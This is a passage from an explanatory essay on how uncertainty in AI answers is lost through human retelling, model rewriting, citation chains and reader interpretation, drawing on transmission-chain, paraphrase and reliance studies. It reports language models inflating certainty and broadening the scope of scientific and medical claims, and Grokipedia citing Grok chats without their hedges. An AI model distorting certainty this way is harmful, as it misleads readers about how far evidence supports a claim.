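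But the forecast retellers mostly kept the claim and dropped the doubt, whereas Liu and Fox Tree's listeners tended to drop the doubtful detail altogether. This is probably because a forecast is pointless without its prediction, while a conversation still makes sense without a number. The coffee answer contains both a central claim and a number that can be left out. Someone retelling it might shorten "about 25% less likely" to "less likely", which does little harm because the figure was the least certain part. The link between coffee and dementia is the point of the answer, so the speaker will keep it with or without its qualifications.

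To follow information through several retellings, researchers use a transmission chain, in which each participant receives only the previous one's version. Xu and Griffiths describe that version, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, as a reconstruction from memory. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in the 1930s under the name "serial reproduction", using stories and pictures. Researchers have since used it for statements of probability, and more recently with language models in place of people.

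In a 2021 conference poster, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler reported a study with 204 participants. They took 24 statements from official documents, such as a forecast that a Russian anti-satellite missile would probably be operational within three years, and passed them along chains of four people. The probability appeared in six formats, which were a word ("likely"), a number ("a 75% chance"), a range ("a 70–80% chance") and combinations of these. Retellers changed the words most often and the bare numbers least often. With words alone, the distortion grew from one person to the next, while in the other five formats it stayed about the same. The poster gives less detail than a full paper would.

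This seems to conflict with another of the forecasting experiments, in which numbers helped very little. Graeber and colleagues added figures to the end of each forecast, so that the speaker predicted, say, a fall of about 8% and claimed to be either more than 90% or only 10% confident. About half the retellers now mentioned reliability, but the loss was still 89%. That percentage slightly understates the improvement, because the figures also made the originals much clearer. Listeners to the originals now rated the strong and weak forecasts 44 points apart instead of 30, so the difference left after retelling was about 5 points instead of 3, which is still tiny.

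Both results make sense if a number is hard to distort but easy to leave out. Salmen and colleagues gave people a sentence or two in which the probability was the main point, so they could hardly omit it. The confidence figure in the forecasts came after a minute of argument, and only a quarter of the retellers repeated it. AI answers are usually more like the forecasts, because they contain a lot of other material to remember. People will probably repeat "a 10% chance" more accurately than "unlikely" if it is what they wanted to know, but not if it comes at the end of a long explanation.

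Probabilities also drift less evenly than reliability does. In Salmen's chains, events that started with a 25% chance moved clearly towards the middle, while those that started at 75% showed no reliable movement. *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, a set of four studies, also describes probabilities rising as participants turned words into numbers and numbers back into words. Those studies built on an earlier finding that people attach a higher number to the same word when the outcome is severe.

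This doesn't contradict the finding that average reliability stays the same, because a listener's trust in a speaker is different from the stated chance of an event. But it suggests a particular risk for medical answers. A chatbot may correctly call a serious side effect unlikely, and after a few retellings the side effect may sound fairly common.

### What people choose to pass on

The participants in the forecasting experiments had to retell what they heard. In ordinary life people can keep quiet, and may be more likely to when a claim comes with doubts. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) looked for this in 2,162,661 tweets about research findings, posted between November 2017 and January 2023. They used a language model to score how uncertain each tweet sounded and compared the scores with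 the number of retweets.

Tweets that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the user's usual got about 4% fewer retweets. People who generally wrote with one standard deviation more uncertainty than others got about 10% fewer. The 4% figure is the better guide to the effect of wording because it compares users with themselves, which removes differences in fame or habits. It also adjusts for features such as the tweet's length and emotional tone, and without those adjustments it is only 2%. The uncertainty scores were rough, correlating at only 0.42 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

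The tweets can't show whether hedging caused the difference, since researchers may hedge more about weaker or duller findings. Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 292 people. They took ten of the tweets and had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each. People were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less.

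The versions were rather extreme. One original tweet reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption. In the uncertain version, the study "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" absorption. Participants never saw the original wording, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of a single "may". Part of the effect it did find could come from the clumsiness of "might potentially".

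Unlike a retelling, a retweet also keeps the hedge word for word. Fewer people see the message, but those who do also see the hedge. The 4% and the 90% loss of reliability measure different things, so the gap between them means little. Selection could be stronger with chatbots, because a user can ask again until the answer is bold enough to share. In December 2025 the forecasting team registered *Endogenous Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), an experiment on whether people choose to pass on an uncertain forecast at all. The registration lists no results yet.

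### From spoken forecasts to written answers

People can copy an AI answer exactly, which the forecast retellers could not do. If somebody pastes sentence 6 of the coffee answer into a group chat, it keeps all its qualifications, and the 90% figure doesn't apply. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (2021) similarly distinguishes learners who copy what they observe, with occasional random errors, from learners who rebuild what they think is most relevant. Many messages about AI answers combine copying and rebuilding, such as a pasted figure inside a sentence the sender wrote.

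Someone who types a summary with the chatbot still open can scroll back, notice sentence 6 and revise the message before sending it, whereas the forecast retellers had to speak from memory. Graeber and colleagues chose speech partly because it strains memory more than writing does, so their 90% is probably too high for a typed summary.

People also lose information when they retell it in writing. The political scientist Taylor Carlson found that they drop part of the political information they pass on this way. Professionals do it too. A RAND Corporation review of the American intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes concluded that the executive summary had dropped several of the report's qualifiers, and that officials treated the conclusions as increasingly definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. The people who wrote the summary presumably had the full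 text in front of them and were working in the run-up to a war, so forgetfulness may not be the whole explanation.

Other differences suggest that everyday retellings of AI answers lose more than the forecasts did. The experiments paid people to be accurate, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight* (Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky, 2004) points out that people sometimes retell events to be accurate and at other times to entertain. Someone trying to entertain has little reason to include a caveat such as "most participants were older adults in Europe and North America". The forecast retellers also spoke within minutes of listening. Someone who repeats a chatbot's answer three weeks later may have forgotten the doubts entirely, in which case a reminder wouldn't help them remember.

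The type of qualification could instead help it survive retelling. The doubts in the coffee answer are mostly specific, such as the possibility that coffee drinkers differ from other people in other ways. If generic phrases are harder to recall, people should repeat a concrete reason for doubt more often than a "maybe". This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

The forecasts also came from anonymous strangers, so listeners had only the recording to go on. A friend who says "ChatGPT told me" names a source that most people already have an opinion about. The name gives listeners some information about reliability, but that information is the same for every answer, so it can't help them judge the coffee claim differently from the warning about bleach. If the model of retelling holds here, listeners will rely on their general opinion of ChatGPT. Someone who trusts it will believe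 the coffee claim too strongly, and someone who thinks it makes everything up may ignore the warning about bleach.

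## How language models change certainty when they rewrite text

A language model can change how certain an answer sounds when it rewrites it, even though it has the whole text in front of it and doesn't forget the doubts the way people do when they retell a forecast. In one chest X-ray report, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind the patient's breastbone might come from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, among other possible causes. When researchers asked the model Qwen3 8B to paraphrase the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease without qualification.

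*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce certainty distortion, a change in expressed certainty when a model rewrites a text whose meaning it should have kept. Certainty distortion differs from factual error because a model could keep every fact in the coffee answer and still turn "caffeine might explain part of the difference" into "caffeine explains part of the difference".

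### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues compare each rewriting with its source:

difference = certainty of the rewriting − certainty of the source

A positive difference means the rewriting sounds more certain than the source. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewritings with a nonzero difference, so it measures how often certainty changes, not by how much.

Certainty is hard to score. Earlier researchers had trained small language models to score one sentence at a time, but the scores barely rose when the wording became more certain. A sentence saying that findings "suggested" something scored 0.997 out of 1, and the same sentence with "strongly support" scored 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore had a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the source and the rewrite side by side, without being told which was which, and judge which sounded more certain. The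 options were "clearly" or "slightly" more certain for either text, or no clear difference. The researchers ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted contradictory answers as no difference.

To check GPT-5.4 mini's judgments against people's, the researchers asked 129 American adults with university degrees which of two sentences sounded surer. Each person compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore a reasonable substitute for a reader, though readers often disagree with one another.

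In a test with known answers, an early version of the judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, but it also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. A distortion rate of 12% or 13% could therefore be mostly noise.

### How often models change it

The source texts were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected for uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewritings with any change in certainty. The last two columns show each model's ratio of rewritings that raised certainty to rewritings that lowered it.

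| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Raised ÷ lowered, science | Raised ÷ lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
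| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The highest figures, around 75%, come from the news task, in which the models were told to write a publishable sentence but not told to preserve anything. This effectively encouraged stronger wording. Claude Haiku and Gemini tended to use openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". Plain paraphrasing is a fairer test, and in that task the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences.

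Most of these changes were slight. If only rewrites judged "clearly" more or less certain are counted, the rate in the news task falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, which is probably a better guide to how often a single rewrite would seriously mislead someone. When slight changes are counted too, the same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences that human journalists wrote about the same findings. The models changed certainty more often, but the journalists worked under different conditions and may have known more about each study.

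Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were exceptions. On the scientific sentences, both raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

The models tended to make hedged sentences more certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences. The same models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. This imbalance can't be explained by very tentative sentences having more room to rise than to fall, because the two quarters are the same size. Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the sentences that were already confident. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show"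 to "Our analysis proves".

Language models raise certainty partly because they shorten text, and hedges are easy to cut. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewritings within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about half of them.

Larger models don't reliably preserve certainty better. In the news task, the share of rewritings that changed certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of its rewritings, slightly more than the smallest GPT model, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% and lowered it in about twice as many. The judge is also a GPT model, which might raise suspicions of bias, but one of the older scoring models ranked the GPT models in the same order.

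A further test on whole documents is more relevant to AI answers, which are longer than one sentence, but its results are less certain. Five models paraphrased or summarised 500 scientific abstracts, and the judge compared the certainty of each claim it could find in both versions. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In whole X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human readers, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

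### Rewriting a rewriting

Several models may rewrite an AI answer in turn. Belem and colleagues simulated this with transmission chains, in which a model paraphrased its own previous output up to five times.

Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, while change in the X-ray sentences kept building up over later rounds. After one round, 20% of Claude Haiku's paraphrases sounded more certain than the radiologist's original, and after five, 40% did. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

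Each step can look harmless. One report said that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). In later versions they "may be present", and finally they "are present". Someone who compared each version only with the one before might accept every change. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so the models had more hedging to remove. Belem and colleagues think this may contribute to the difference but don't claim to have shown it.

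### Asking a model to preserve certainty

To keep models from changing how certain a text sounds, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (make things up), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

With all three instructions, the average rate of distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewritings. The first two did not change the tilt towards certainty, but the third roughly balanced increases and decreases.

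The errors balance only on average. If a model overstates the link between coffee and dementia and understates the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, the two errors cancel out in the statistics, but both readers are still misinformed. Still, the instruction takes only a few words and removes a systematic bias, so makers of summarising tools have little reason to leave it out. A tool could also compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that changed the level of certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest this check but didn't test it, and they mention training as another possibility.

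### A hundred steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, of 100 steps each, with a looser task. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. At the end, the model wrote a version for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each chain 100 times.

The first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 details that the researchers could track, such as names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 of the 26 survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and by the end the article was down to about 50 words. Preparing the text for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

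The city's name survived in every chain, and mentions of the city council survived in half of them. People's names survived in between a quarter and half. Hedges, quotations and percentages survived in fewer than a quarter, and half the hedges were gone after a single step. The single-step figure is the most useful one for ordinary sharing, since hardly any answer will pass through 100 models. Ghafouri and Ferrara also say that attributions disappear, but they didn't track attributions separately, and the closest category they tracked was quotations.

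The article contained only two hedges, and one of them, "acknowledged concerns", is barely a hedge. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims become plain assertions by the end of the chain, but the chains may often have dropped those claims entirely, because the claims on the list disappeared as fast as the hedges. If a chain drops "the budget is likely to increase", nobody receives an overconfident version of it. People can also leave out a hedged number when they retell something.

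Another of their studies gives better evidence about attribution. The original text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and attributed each to some people. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained. The model had often replaced them with a framework of principles attributed to no one. All the texts initially included the caveat that every approach has costs, and 59% still included it at the end.

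### What readers made of the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either an original text or the version from the end of a chain, in studies of about 200 participants each. Readers of the original library article averaged 81% correct on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the transmitted version. Many of the answers were no longer in the transmitted text, so the gap is weak evidence about how well readers remembered it. Only 1% of its readers could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan, while 88% knew how many residents supported it. They noticed that something was missing and rated the shorter article less informative.

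Readers didn't notice any such problem with certainty. They read two texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, one heavily hedged and one very assertive. On a seven-point scale, the hedged text's credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 after the chain of rewrites, and the assertive text's rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also thought the rewritten versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, and they were about one point more willing to share the hedged text after it had lost its hedges.

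These preferences are partly reasonable, because the researchers wrote the sweetener texts to express too little or too much confidence, and a version in between reads better than either. But readers saw only the wording, not the evidence, so they couldn't tell whether the new level of confidence was justified. They could likewise prefer a summary of the coffee answer that sounds sensible but expresses more confidence than the studies support.

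### Inflation or convergence

The sweetener texts also produced the result that seems to conflict with Belem and colleagues' findings. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of the same passage, ranging from one in which sweeteners "might be considered by some" as substitutes for sugar to one that called their effect a "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they all converged on about 4.4. The hedged versions became more assertive, as Belem and colleagues would expect, but the assertive ones became less so, by a slightly larger amount.

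The choice of model probably isn't the main reason for the conflict, because Belem and colleagues tested a closely related model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it was among those that raised certainty most often. But the two models aren't identical, and the results for Llama and GPT-5.4 show how much the direction of change can vary between models.

The measures differ more. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored each text on its own, an approach that Belem and colleagues rejected because it missed small differences. Such a scale could make the final texts look more alike than they are, but it could hardly account for the whole effect, since the gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

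How a model changes certainty also depends on the task. A model asked to pass on "the important parts" can drop "undeniably" as easily as "perhaps", whereas a model asked to paraphrase a sentence has to replace each with something. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) found a similar pattern in summaries of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Relative to length, the summaries contained fewer tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty than the transcripts.

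The summaries in that study also made misleading videos look more reliable. A second model mistook 1 of 64 misleading videos for sound when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries. With the full transcripts, however, it also wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos. The sample is small and the summarising model is old. Wake and colleagues conclude that changes in certainty alone don't explain the errors, since the summaries had also lost much of the emotional and conversational language that might have helped identify the misleading videos.

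The starting texts probably explain most of the disagreement. Scientists seldom call a result a mathematical fact, and a radiologist who is sure writes "The right lung is clear". Such sentences contain no exaggeration for a model to remove, so their certainty has little room to fall, while the certainty of the hedged sentences around them can still rise. If models generally drift towards plain statement, the drift would look like inflation in ordinary scientific and medical writing, but like convergence in Ghafouri and Ferrara's collection, where half the texts overclaimed. Belem and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well, because they too found that models often lowered the certainty of the most confident scientific sentences.

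The explanation is incomplete because it can't account for "We show" becoming "Our analysis proves". It could be tested directly by having the same models paraphrase the sweetener texts and the pairwise judge compare the results.

If the explanation is roughly right, a language model is fairly unlikely to weaken a plainly worded warning. Most models lowered the certainty of fewer than 16% of the firmest X-ray sentences, so "never mix bleach and ammonia" should usually change less when a model rewrites it than when a flatmate retells it. A rewrite is more likely to make the coffee answer inaccurate, because its accuracy depends on its hedges.

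### Limits of scope

A rewrite can keep a hedge and still claim too much if it drops the words that limit whom or what a finding covers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee studied this in 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

A summary can broaden a study's findings in at least three ways. It can replace a statement about the particular people studied with one about a whole category, such as "youths with type 2 diabetes". It can also change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one study reads as a general fact. One study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Finally, a summary can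 turn a finding into a recommendation. Another study found that two particular doses of a diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts and 89 of Llama 3.3's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with summaries by medical experts for a professional newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, and summaries from a university press office might have contained broad conclusions more often.

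Broad statements can be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified them. They counted a change of tense as broadening even where few readers would notice it. Leaving out a dose, a time limit or a group of patients is more serious, and a hedge doesn't make up for it. "Coffee may protect against dementia" keeps some doubt but omits that most of the participants were older adults in Europe and North America.

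Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's summaries of the medical abstracts went from 46 broad conclusions to 87, and only Claude tended to improve. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the instruction backfires in the same way as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, instructions helped a little, but only the one that mentioned certainty corrected the bias. Specifying in the prompt exactly what to keep, such as the dose and the group studied, therefore seems more likely to work than a general request for accuracy, although neither team tested that wording.

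The two studies' results also differ on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At the lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion. Temperature may affect scope and certainty differently, so a setting that preserves one may not preserve the other. Most people who use a chatbot can't change its temperature.

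The main weakness of Peters and Chin-Yee's evidence is the age of the models. They chose the oldest in January 2024 and tested the newest in March 2025, and companies have since replaced all of them. Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, but that trend may not have continued. Belem and colleagues' results from 2026 are a better guide to recent models, but they cover certainty, not scope. Claude had a good record on scope, but a later Claude model was among the worst on certainty in the news task.

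### When AI answers come back as sources

A rewritten text can also become a source for the next reader or model. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied 883,858 of its articles, almost the entire site, over the following three days. They found that the articles cited conversations with Grok that users had shared by public link 1,050 times, and Grok's own X account 232 times.

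The shared conversations made up only about one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's citations, and the count is more than a year old. Triedman also worked part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Grokipedia's rival, Wikipedia, although anyone with a copy of the articles could repeat the count. Even a few such citations can do harm, because a footnote makes a claim look checked, and here it may lead back to the same chatbot's answer to a user's question.

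One of the conversations began with a user asking Grok for damaging material about a European politician. Grok gave a long answer and closed by describing its findings as "some solid, some speculative". The introduction to the politician's Grokipedia article contains a statement from that answer and cites the conversation. It omits the closing hedge and the fact that the user had asked for only one side. Even a careful editor would have had trouble keeping the hedge, because Grok applied it to the whole answer without identifying the speculative parts.

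## How readers interpret hedges, disclaimers and AI labels

Even when a hedge is kept through cropping, retelling and rewriting, it can mislead, because readers disagree about what it means. Suppose a neighbour receives the sentence "Coffee may lower the risk of dementia" and takes "may" to mean a 20% chance, while his wife takes it to mean 60%. Both are ordinary interpretations of the word.

### From words to percentages

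*If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) describes the best-known early test of how readers interpret probability words. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked about two dozen NATO officers who read intelligence reports for a living to turn the probability words in a set of sentences into percentages. The officers agreed on some words but differed widely on others.

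In a much larger test, an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, 5,174 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the figures below from Kucharski's data. The last column leaves out the lowest 10% and highest 10% of answers.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
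| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

People mostly agree on what phrases for very high or very low probabilities mean, but they disagree about those in the middle, where most hedges fall. They disagree most about "realistic possibility". Kucharski writes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence assessments define it as a 40–50% chance, but the typical quiz-taker puts it higher. The quiz-takers were volunteers, mostly well educated and from Britain or the United States, and a more varied group might disagree even more.

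A few people may also have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski gives this as a reason for dropping extreme answers from his analysis. Someone skimming a screenshot could easily make the same mistake.

Each person tends to use a word fairly consistently from day to day, according to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, so people have little reason to suspect that others use it differently. How people interpret a word also depends on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The paper also gives politeness as a reason for hedging. "You might have misunderstood this" often means that you did,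 and a reader who is used to polite hedges may discount one that expresses real uncertainty.

Laypeople greatly overestimate how common a "rare" side effect is. European guidelines for drug leaflets define "rare" as affecting between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that laypeople put "rare" at about 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high. A chatbot that correctly copies the word from a leaflet will therefore alarm many of the people who see it. In 10 of the 12 groups asked, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

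Numbers help most when they are right next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors had in mind. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range:

overlap = width of the part the two ranges share ÷ width from the lowest to the highest end of either

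Readers interpret a phrase like "very unlikely" more accurately when the official range follows it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". In one study, people gave the range they thought a phrase meant, and their score was the overlap with the official range divided by the span the two ranges covered together. An answer of 1–15% against an official range of 5–20% scores 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%. People who saw only the words averaged 32%, while those who saw the bracketed range averaged 66%. Putting the range behind a link or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. In an earlier study of climate reports, people clicked on such a link only one time in eight. A bracketed range also stays visible in a screenshot, unlike one behind a link or in a pop-up.

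Even the order of words and numbers in a hedge seems to matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment comparing "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "won't happen". When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one.

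Some hedges can't be replaced with numbers. The coffee answer says that caffeine "might" explain part of the difference, and there is no basis for replacing that word with a percentage. A percentage also wouldn't fix the ambiguity in "Coffee may prevent dementia", which a reader could take to mean that researchers aren't sure or that coffee prevents dementia in some people.

### Whether a chatbot's hedges mean anything

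A reader who correctly takes "likely" to mean 75% will still trust a chatbot's "likely" claims too much if only half of them are true. So a chatbot has to understand words like "likely" as people do and also use them accurately.

Models interpret expressions of likelihood fairly well. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to give somewhat higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. But people's average is misleading here, because some take the word to mean barely above zero and others about fifty-fifty.

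Language models are better at expressing uncertainty consistently than at choosing the right words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by giving them sets of simulated predictions and having them pick a phrase for each set from a fixed list. The models usually picked the same phrase for the same data, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the probability rose. Calculating the probability for them didn't solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them.

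The models in that experiment were at least given the evidence. When a model hedges its own answer, the hedge is supposed to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers with a given hedge were correct, and found that the ranking of the hedges changed from one set of questions to another. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted GPT-4o's hedges into the numbers that people attach to them. On science questions, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard statistical methods did. On school mathematics, they did worse than chance. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hedge is as informative as a careful reader takes it to be.

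### Experiments with hedged AI answers

People rely less on a chatbot's answer when it hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on its opening phrase. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "It's most likely" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones. Cropping "I think" from an answer therefore leaves the kind of sentence that people rely on most, though the person sharing it might expect it to read as neutral.

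Rathi and colleagues also gave bilingual people hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its translation in English. Hedging is routine in Japanese, including in GPT-4o's replies. When the researchers prompted the model to express its confidence, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. A hedged English answer may therefore lose much of its caution when translated literally into Japanese.

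An older experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether hedges help people get the right answer. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The first-person hedges made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and they got more questions right. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but those effects could have been due to chance.

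The gain in accuracy probably depends on how often the AI was wrong. It got half the questions wrong, and the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Doubting an AI with that error rate helps, whatever prompts the doubt. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

First-person hedges also have a drawback when copied as text, which Kim and colleagues had no reason to test. If somebody pastes a chatbot's "I'm not sure" into a message, the "I" seems to refer to the sender, whereas in a screenshot it clearly refers to the chatbot.

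*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) connected hedges to the model's chance of being right. In the experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see.

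One measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but ratings from people who read the ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the information about reliability in the models' probabilities.

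The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. People were more confident when the explanations sounded more sure. When the researchers counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't choose better answers themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you don't know the right one, and people who receive a screenshot often don't.

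Longer explanations also made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. If this carries over to excerpts, cropping a long answer to one sentence raises trust by removing the hedges and lowers it by removing the length. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The models used were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date, but the findings are mainly about how people read.

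A chatbot could also show its uncertainty visually. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals on individual words, on the relations between things in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Signals on individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Signals on relations made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. More detail about uncertainty therefore doesn't always help, even when readers see all of it.

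### Statements with no hedge and no limits

"Coffee protects memory" is a generic, a statement about a category with no indication of how many of its members it covers. The exact meaning of a generic is hard to determine because it can be true despite exceptions. For example, "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't. A scientist may write the coffee sentence as shorthand for one study's average result, but a reader may take it as a promise that coffee will protect their memory.

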